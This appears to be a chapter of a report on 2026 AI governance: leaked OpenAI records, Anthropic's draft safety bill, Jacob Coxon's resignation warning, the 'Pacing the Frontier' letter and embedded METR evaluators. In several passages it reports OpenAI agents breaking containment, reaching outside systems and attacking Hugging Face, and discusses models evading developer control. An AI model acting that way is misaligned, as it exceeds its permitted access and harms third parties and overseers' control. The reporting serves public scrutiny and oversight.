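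But Sutskever also said that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. He said the experience taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. The memo is therefore good evidence of what a senior insider told the board, but weaker evidence that each incident happened as he described. It also doesn't show whether OpenAI released an unsafe model, which is what most safety campaigners want to know.

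Musk and OpenAI then argued over passages from Brockman's private journal, written in 2017 and made public in January 2026. In them, he worried that if OpenAI adopted a for-profit structure soon after committing itself to the nonprofit, the commitment would have been a lie. Musk's side treated this as close to a confession. OpenAI published longer extracts and accused Musk of leaving out the context.

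The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, decided that month that a jury should hear the case. Musk's claims depended on what the founders had promised him and what they did with his money, and OpenAI argued that he had sued too late in any event. A verdict for either side on those points would not settle whether Altman misled his board.

Changes at OpenAI are difficult to trace to these records. The company's largest concession on governance came in May 2025, when it dropped a plan to take its business out of the nonprofit's control, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. By then the founders' emails were public and Musk was campaigning against the plan, which may have added to the pressure. *The OpenAI Files* and Sutskever's testimony came too late to influence the decision.

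### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported, citing three people with knowledge of the efforts, that Anthropic had quietly been pitching its own AI safety bill in Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and the full text was soon online. Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices, so whoever gave it to the press may well have been a congressional aide and not an Anthropic employee.

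Much of the draft concerned disclosure. It would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

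Most of the argument was about what the government could do next. Only the Commerce Department could seek an order to stop a model, and only from the federal district court in Washington, DC. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to explain why a less restrictive measure would not work. Politico listed three sources of risk that would count: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model that evades its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds a fourth, automated AI research that makes those dangers worse.

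Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes other details that made the power harder to use. The Commerce Secretary would have to sign off on the case personally, and the judge would make a fresh decision rather than defer to the department. A stop order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. Wiblin doubted that a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would qualify, because the draft defined an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". This is a serious problem for a law about loss of control, because an evaluator might become quite sure that a model is dangerous long before anyone can say when the harm will come.

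The threshold in Anthropic's bill governed the new power to stop a model. Anthropic left the government's existing powers, such as export controls, in place, and kept the ordinary state law under which victims can sue. Some critics therefore went too far, such as Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), which concluded that the government would be unable to regulate a model that threatened only a few lives.

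Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, caused at least as much anger. Under the draft, states could no longer require developers to publish safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents. Wiblin thought this would undo most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft also contained a clause about state orders, whether by statute, court decree or other means, to suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In the leaked version, this clause was not attached to the part that displaced state law, so states would have kept the power to issue such orders. The drafters probably intended to remove that power, but readers could not tell whether they had settled on doing so. This mattered because eight states were already suing OpenAI and asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models without adequate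 safeguards.

Critics compared the leaked draft bill with Anthropic's earlier promises. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company's policy framework, published at the same time, said Congress should not override state law unless it enacted a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, argued that the bill failed this condition because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws. The blogger thezvi collected his comments with many others in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode thought passing the bill would leave people less protected than they already were.

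Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and liked its provisions on evaluators' access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. That bill would license evaluators and let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. Bullock argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also praised the access for evaluators, but said on 19 October that the draft would let companies write and relax their own safety standards.

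Anthropic had a reason to fear a strong federal power. In June the government used export controls to force it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. That same month, Amodei had asked for a power to block dangerous models, but with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted. A demanding court procedure is one such measure. It is less clear why the states should lose their powers too, since a hostile administration does not control California. As a fix, Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court.

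Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his statement at length. Cimino said that the draft turned ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He defended a meaningful burden of proof as a guard against abuse, but agreed that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. On preemption, he said that a strong national standard could justify overriding some state laws, but that states would keep their laws on whistleblowers and the protection of children.

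He also said that the damage threshold came directly from California law. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because California uses the threshold to define the risks that developers must plan for and disclose, while Anthropic was using it to decide when a court may stop a model. The right threshold for stopping a model can be higher or lower than the right one for disclosure.

Cimino's best point was that the draft covers internal models. A court could halt a developer's own use of a dangerous model, and developers would have to report when a model broke containment and gained access to outside systems. OpenAI's agents did both in the summer, with a model the company never meant to release. The blogger thezvi objected that the Hugging Face attack "would not trigger anything" under the draft's high thresholds. By Cimino's account, the attack would have to be reported, but thezvi is probably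 right that it would not trigger a stop order.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the language on preemption. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Wiblin pointed out that requiring a company to have an off switch is different from being able to order the company to use it. Cimino did not offer states the power to order a shutdown, and he gave no date for the revision. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication. On 5 November Baker Botts, a law firm, still described the October text as an early, private draft.

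### Whether documents did more than testimony

People made more precise demands when they had internal documents to cite. Hawley could demand every version of a named set of rules. Anthropic's critics could point to a single clause and propose different wording, and a company official answered them subject by subject within two days. By contrast, a resigning Anthropic researcher's general warning in September "jolted awake" some lawmakers, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), and drew attention to a Senate bill already in preparation.

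More precise demands did not always achieve more, though. Hawley's exact request to Meta got him part of what he wanted, while a bill he defended with the accounts of bereaved families passed his committee unanimously. The families could describe harm, whereas the leaked rules showed only what Meta had permitted, not how often bots behaved that way or what happened to the children involved.

The OpenAI records suggest that documents and testimony are most useful together. Someone who read only Sutskever's 52-page memo might have taken its accusations and screenshots as proof. Hagey had already reported that much of the supporting material came from Murati, and Sutskever acknowledged under questioning that he had not checked some of her claims. The messages about Zuckerberg's decisions in the New Mexico case were also second-hand, and the obvious next step would be to question the people who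 wrote them.

These are only three cases, and two of them were unusually easy to judge. People can object to a rule about romantic talk with children without technical training, and a lawyer can assess a draft bill quickly. A leaked safety test of a new model would be harder to judge. Readers would need to know how the company ran the test, which safeguards were on and whether later versions did better, and they would probably need someone from the testing team to explain it.

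### What can go wrong with leaked documents

Whoever releases documents chooses which ones. Stone accused New Mexico's attorney general of "cherry-picking", and the complaint is partly fair, since a litigant publishes what helps its case. But Meta was poorly placed to make it after refusing to release its own revised rules. OpenAI responded better to the extracts from Brockman's journal, because it published more of the text. Even then, readers had only the extracts that Musk and OpenAI had each chosen, not the complete journal.

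Internal documents can lack context even when no one has hidden it. Meta's standards included a warning that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. They set the outer limit of what a bot could do rather than instructing it to flirt with children, but that limit was still indefensible. The stray clause on state orders in Anthropic's draft could have been a deliberate plan, an abandoned one or an editing mistake.

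Forging internal documents has also become much easier. In January 2026 an anonymous Reddit post with 86,000 upvotes accused a food delivery company of calculating a "desperation score" for its drivers so that it could offer the most desperate ones lower pay. Casey Newton, a journalist, contacted the poster, who sent him a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical paper marked confidential. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first. He then ran the badge through Google's Gemini, which found the hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add to images. When he asked for a name and a professional profile, the source broke off contact. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company told Newton that real companies do not lay out their sinister plans in one convenient document.

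Newton observed that for most of his career such a paper would have seemed credible because it would have taken so long to forge. That argument no longer works, and the watermark check helps only when the forger has used a tool that leaves one. Reporters will have to rely more on knowing who their source is. This hurts honest employees, who have the same reasons to stay anonymous that the hoaxer claimed. The surest check is to ask the company, as Reuters did with Meta, but that gives the company time to edit the document or look for the leaker, and a dishonest company can deny everything.

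Some genuine documents also contain things that should stay private. Meta's standards set out which requests for sexual images of celebrities its bots should refuse and how they could deflect them, which would help anyone trying to get around the refusals. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but found this frustrating, because such rules are among the best descriptions of how a chatbot should behave. The risk is greater with security tests. The full record of the attack on Hugging Face would presumably include the methods the agents used to break in. A careful reporter can quote the passages that matter and hold back the rest, as Reuters did with a document of over 200 pages, but then readers have to trust the reporter's selection.

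## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the demand for evidence

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a seven-post thread on X warning that AI could kill everyone. He released no documents and described no incident that was not already public. His thread still reached a far larger audience than any earlier resignation from an AI company, and within two days journalists were arguing about whether he should have offered proof.

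### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the opening post. He accused both of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives".

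The later posts got less attention. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ published a translation of the whole thread in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. In the second post, Coxon predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. In the third, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and that executives who sound measured in the press privately admit they are afraid.

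He then explained why they carry on. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he said, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they didn't expect any rival to behave responsibly. The comment about OpenAI is slightly inconsistent with the third post, since people who haven't absorbed a danger can hardly fear it earnestly. Perhaps he meant that they accept the danger in theory but don't feel it.

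In the fifth post, he called joining this race an arrogant gamble that nobody should start from a private company's office chat. He was more hopeful in the sixth. He thought warning shots such as the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for American laboratories to agree on a pace of development. He added that preventing a global race might take more drastic steps, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. In the last post, he asked other researchers whether they wanted to stay quiet or use the moment to call for different conditions.

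Coxon had also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's Greek summary of the interview, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but believed that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

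### The shares he gave up and what he had seen

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He therefore gave up the prospect of shares, whereas in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo had expected to give up shares he had already earned at OpenAI. The prospect was still worth a lot, because Anthropic was reportedly planning to list on the stock market within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

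Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from talking up Anthropic's value. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still has a financial stake in the industry. But a ban on improving models would probably make those shares less valuable, so greed is an unlikely motive for suggesting one. He was also able to call OpenAI irresponsible in public while holding its shares. Under the exit terms that OpenAI withdrew in 2024, a former employee who did that might have lost their shares.

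Some of Coxon's opponents dispute how long he worked at Anthropic. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) cites the commentator Jordan Schachtel, who put it at under two months based on a photograph from a July conference. Even by Coxon's own figure, he had little time to learn how the company makes decisions.

He told Mills that in those months he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". If he saw no corners cut at Anthropic, he can't produce documents showing that the company cut them. His account of Anthropic also appears to contradict his opening post, unless he considers joining the race irresponsible however careful a company is, as his fifth post suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher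 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads him similarly, as saying that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure on it.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He replied on X that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

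Hubinger's estimate supports Coxon less closely than most reports implied, because it runs to about 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of this decade. According to Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* (2026), Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low and mainly fears superintelligence that might emerge once systems improve themselves.

Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that senior scientists at OpenAI also backed the claim that AI could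 threaten humanity.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. They are also better evidence, because Hubinger, who says there is no plan yet, runs the research that is supposed to solve the problem. Coxon, by contrast, worked on pre-training and had been at the company for a few months.

### How the post spread

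The post had 115 million views by the evening of 9 September and more than 170 million later that month, though X can count several views from one reader. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026) gives these figures in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* and points out that more senior people had said much the same thing before.

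He attributes the difference mainly to timing. Polls on data centres had turned against the industry in February and March, and by September 77 per cent of Americans in one survey were worried about electricity prices. The summer's break-ins had also given people a concrete example of AI agents doing damage nobody had asked for. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon "stumbled into" this situation with no idea what was coming.

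Others suspected a campaign, including Parker Thayer of Capital Research, who called the post the start of a sophisticated, well-funded operation to help Democrats regulate AI. Townhall lists several grounds for suspicion. Coxon had an exclusive Wall Street Journal interview ready, although his X account had almost no followers. Three well-known AI safety advocates, including Kokotajlo, shared the post within 15 minutes. In 2022, Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds AI safety advocacy and has invested in Anthropic.

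Most of this evidence is weak. People who campaign about AI risk would probably share a post like Coxon's quickly, and a scholarship four years earlier mainly suggests that he has been worried about AI for some time. Townhall concedes that none of it necessarily disproves what he said.

In late September, the publication Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon as the post went viral. It had a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview, and two people with direct knowledge confirmed the arrangement. The firm also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. On the same day as the email, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all."

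RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) treats this as proof of deception. Coxon made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, saying he had worked with no organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He acknowledged that about ten people in a group chat had helped amplify it. An email from the following day is consistent with that account. His answer to Baier, "Not at all", is much harder to defend, because the question covered the publicity as well as the post, and a firm was then seeking interviews for him. RedState adds that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who heads an institute that Yudkowsky founded, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm may have known about the post before 8 September, but RedState gives no date for the bookings.

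The newsletter Obsolete answers that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good argument against the whole response having been manufactured, but it doesn't rule out a push at the start. Lichtenberg notes that large shifts of opinion can begin with arbitrary things like which accounts share a post first, so ten helpful people in a group chat might have mattered quite a lot.

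Planning publicity for a warning isn't improper. The people who signed the 2024 letter had a lawyer and a story in the New York Times. Coxon would have done better to say he had help, because his denial gave his opponents something to discuss other than AI. But even Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, which covers the Pirate Wires report in detail, notes that the report doesn't challenge his claims about the risk.

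A different accusation is that warnings like his serve Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argues that AI companies make frightening claims to promote their models and to obtain regulation that suits them. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, in an interview carried by the broadcaster TPT, replied that Coxon had left the company and so had no obvious gain from such rules. Coxon also called Anthropic irresponsible shortly before its planned stock market listing and suggested that it might have to stop improving its product, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic arranged his warning.

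### What the critics wanted

The more serious criticism came from technology journalists who did not claim that Coxon was a plant. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) quotes two of them and adds a long list of her own criticisms.

Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted "actual proof and receipts showing specific instances of that negligence", so that somebody could correct it and the public would know what he meant. Without them, she thought, the post would only raise anxiety and lead to "terrible policy". Lorenz is also critical of the industry. In May she had exposed a political group that was offering influencers money to promote fear of Chinese AI. The group was allied to a fund that OpenAI's president helps to finance.

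Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, objected to calling Coxon a "whistleblower". He said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic" because Coxon had not revealed any non-public information about the practices that worried him. In Krietzberg's view, Coxon was complaining about broad ideas rather than wrongdoing at a particular company.

Forlini complains that the thread left readers frightened with nothing to do. A friend who reports on the arts had asked her what to do about the coming apocalypse, and she couldn't find an answer in it. Coxon did not identify a project that somebody could shut down. He published no emails or screenshots, and gave no example of leaders ignoring signs that they were losing control of the technology. He suggested no legislation, named nobody who should resign and proposed no better way for Anthropic to research new models.

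She thought the subject extremely serious, respected him for forgoing the shares and rejected the view that he had done more harm than good. Axios took a similar position. In a note to readers in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), it called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but argued that members of Congress needed to hear them.

Gizmodo had accused Sharma of vagueposting seven months earlier, with more justification, because its writer could not work out what Sharma was concerned about. Coxon was clear that he feared self-improving AI would escape human control and kill people. His critics made two separate complaints, that he gave no evidence and that he did not tell people what to do, though neither omission would make his warning false.

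### Whether the warning is true

Coxon made three claims that need different evidence. He said that AI could kill everyone by about 2030, that the people building it believe this, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are behaving irresponsibly.

The claim about what people believe is the best supported, because named staff confirmed much of it on the record. It is also the easiest for a company to confirm or undermine. Azeem Azhar, an investor and researcher quoted by SiliconANGLE, said that if Anthropic is honest, the risk of extinction ought to appear in its S-1, the prospectus US companies must publish before selling shares to the public. He called this the best test of whether the company seriously believes in that risk.

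Azhar's test is unusually easy to check because it specifies the company and the document, and the listing sets the date. A paragraph on extinction might be only weak evidence of sincerity, since lawyers put every risk they can think of into a prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits. Leaving it out would be stronger evidence of insincerity, because the omission would be hard to explain after what Hubinger wrote.

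No leaked document could settle whether AI will kill everyone. An internal test might show what a model can do today, but Coxon's claim is about systems that don't exist yet. The available evidence is mostly expert opinion, and it is shaky. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked about such an outcome resulting specifically from humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical respondent said 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. The answers evidently depend heavily on how the question is worded.

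Hubinger's number is a personal judgement of the same kind. Many researchers give a far lower one, and some say zero, because they don't expect the sudden leap in ability that the argument depends on. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The size of the audience doesn't help to show which estimate is right. Lichtenberg uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible as people keep hearing it. This happens as readily with true claims as with false ones.

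Lorenz's demand for proof is strongest against the remaining claim, that the companies are irresponsible. If Coxon meant that particular managers had ignored particular dangers, he should have given at least one example, and he told Mills that he had none for Anthropic. If he meant that nobody should be running this race, the evidence is public, since both companies say they are trying to build such systems. Readers who agree with him about the danger can still disagree about whether a cautious company should stay in the race. In his thread, Coxon explains Anthropic's reasoning fairly and rejects it, but he does little to show that it is wrong.

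### Whether it revealed anything new

Krietzberg is right that this was not whistleblowing in the strict sense. Coxon gave an opinion about publicly known conduct. The one partial exception is his statement that executives are more frightened in private than they sound in the press, which concerns something outsiders can't observe. He named no executive, so nobody could check the statement from his post alone. Marks's remark about senior employees comes closest to confirming it.

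Obsolete says the warning wasn't news to people who follow AI, which seems fair, since Geoffrey Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak about the same risk. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a panic among millions of people who had just discovered that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The warning could therefore still be new to voters and legislators who might act on it. That is a reasonable defence of the post as publicity, but it doesn't answer people who wanted to know what happens inside the companies.

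Coxon's defenders can say he had good reason to withhold documents. An employee who posts internal emails on X, as Forlini wanted, risks a lawsuit over confidentiality or trade secrets, and whistleblower laws would probably offer little protection. A confidential report to a regulator would have been much safer, but Lorenz and Forlini would not have seen it.

The law still allowed Coxon to say in general terms whether he had seen warnings ignored at OpenAI, where he had spent most of his career, although a careful lawyer might have advised against it. He may also have had nothing to leak. His public statements don't suggest that he was holding back a particular incident.

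If so, his critics were asking for the wrong sort of evidence. The more alarming possibility is that no one at these companies is hiding a scandal, and that they are building something they don't know how to control. If they have no plan for controlling it, there is no incriminating email to find. Hubinger's admission, which he made under his own name as a current employee, is about as close to proof as one could expect.

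Coxon may also have made it easier for others to speak. Forlini herself suggests that a warning without details sets a precedent for colleagues who don't want to carry the burden of proof. Hubinger, Marks and Benton responded publicly within days, but more than 1,100 staff of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support ways of slowing development. The three who responded were also repeating a view that Anthropic's leaders have expressed for years, so they took less risk than someone disclosing a failed safety test would have. If many more people speak out in equally general terms, Lorenz and Forlini will have the same complaint.

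### Whether it told anyone what to do

Forlini's statement that Coxon suggested no legislation is too strong. Coxon proposed that American laboratories agree on the pace of development, and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, which would almost certainly need a law and probably a treaty. Neither idea gave the general public a role, which may be why Forlini's friend found nothing to do, but readers who reached the sixth post found ideas for action as well as reasons for fear.

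Neither proposal does well on the test for checkable demands. Coxon said the American laboratories should make pacing agreements, but not what pace they should agree on, by when, or how anyone could check that they kept to it. He was even vaguer about the ban, writing only that preventing a global race might require something like it. He did not say who would impose it, how long it should last, or what would count as an improvement. The definition of improvement matters because a company could stop training larger models and still make its existing ones much more capable with better software around them.

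Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already made a more definite proposal, which specified when a pause would end. According to Common Dreams, they said the week before Coxon's post that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal system of regulation. Coxon's post therefore did not prompt their bill, although some accounts conflate the two. After the post, Sanders repeated the promise in public, as Fortune (2026) reported, and cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

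Politicians did respond to a general warning, at least with words. Forlini suspected that a more specific one might already have produced change, but this is hard to judge because she was writing only two days after the post. The 2024 leak of OpenAI's exit papers got results within a week, but it identified a clause that the company could delete, and a race between companies can't be removed that way.

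The other omissions vary in importance. Naming executives who should resign would have achieved little if, as Coxon argued, competition drives all of them to behave the same way. His failure to name a project matters more. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public release. Coxon could then have named the project in his interviews without revealing any secret, and asked OpenAI to stop it until the company met a stated condition.

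The absence of a plan could also have become a demand. In his last post, Coxon asked researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". A closely related demand would be for Anthropic and OpenAI to publish, by a fixed date, how they intend to control a system that improves itself, and to let outside experts review the plan before any such training begins. A company might publish a bad plan, but outsiders could then criticise it without leaked documents.

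## Policy demands attached to insider warnings

Jacob Coxon's critics complained in September 2026 that his warning gave readers nothing to do, but other people made many suggestions that year. Six weeks before he resigned, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a request to the US government. Within a week of his post, a digital rights group had also urged Congress to regulate, and the head of Anthropic had promised to let outside inspectors into the company. The group asked Congress not to defer to men like him. Some of these demands are much easier to check than others.

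### "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its signatories asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools so the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They meant development by AI systems that do AI research, which the leading companies think they may be close to building. The full text, which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and nobody yet has the means to coordinate a slowdown.

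The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi quotes a rough count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. The letter is therefore good evidence that many senior researchers are worried, but it doesn't show what most employees think.

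OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' call for a slowdown. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Employees of OpenAI or Anthropic took little risk by signing a document their employer supported. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, by contrast, asked companies to give up power over their own staff.

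The letter asks for tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) put it, not for a slowdown now, so Gold's headline was misleading. The policy writer Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by then, signed because he thought having no plan for slowing down would be negligent, although he did not know whether or when anyone would need one. Verification methods and international agreements take a long time to build, so a government that waits for an emergency will probably be too late. The modest wording also let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

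Companies could also endorse the letter and carry on at full speed, because it does not specify what would show that it is time to slow down. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at another AI company, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Companies do have a legal reason to hesitate. Some fear that an agreement among rivals to slow down would break competition law, according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

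Some employees wanted more than the letter asked for. After Coxon's post, six people told the reporters that AI workers were urging executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. Others had formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as a side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers act collectively. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down if its rivals did too.

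The US government has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Any international arrangement to slow AI development would probably need a similar channel, but a hotline alone can't slow development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, the Saturday after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow the improvement of AI models because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

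Amodei's plan had three steps. Frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and Amodei committed it to doing so at once. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

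This proposal directly addresses the difficulty that makes whistleblowing necessary. An embedded evaluator can see much of what employees see, but doesn't depend on the company for shares or a career. In May 2026, an evaluator at OpenAI might have heard about the agents' message board while the company still had time to prevent the attack. METR got into OpenAI that summer, but only after the attack and only for six days.

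Altman promised that OpenAI "will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. His post gave no date and named no evaluator, so an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI was late.

By 15 October, six METR employees had desks and company computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

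The right to publish was harder to settle. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could say. Anthropic ultimately gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are much better than METR's August terms with OpenAI, which let OpenAI strike out any non-public information.

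Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He is probably right that they will miss things, but they could still find problems that outsiders would otherwise never hear about, so his argument supports sending more evaluators rather than none. Anthropic also chose who would inspect it, which is a more awkward problem. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that neither Anthropic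 nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full employee-like access it promised.

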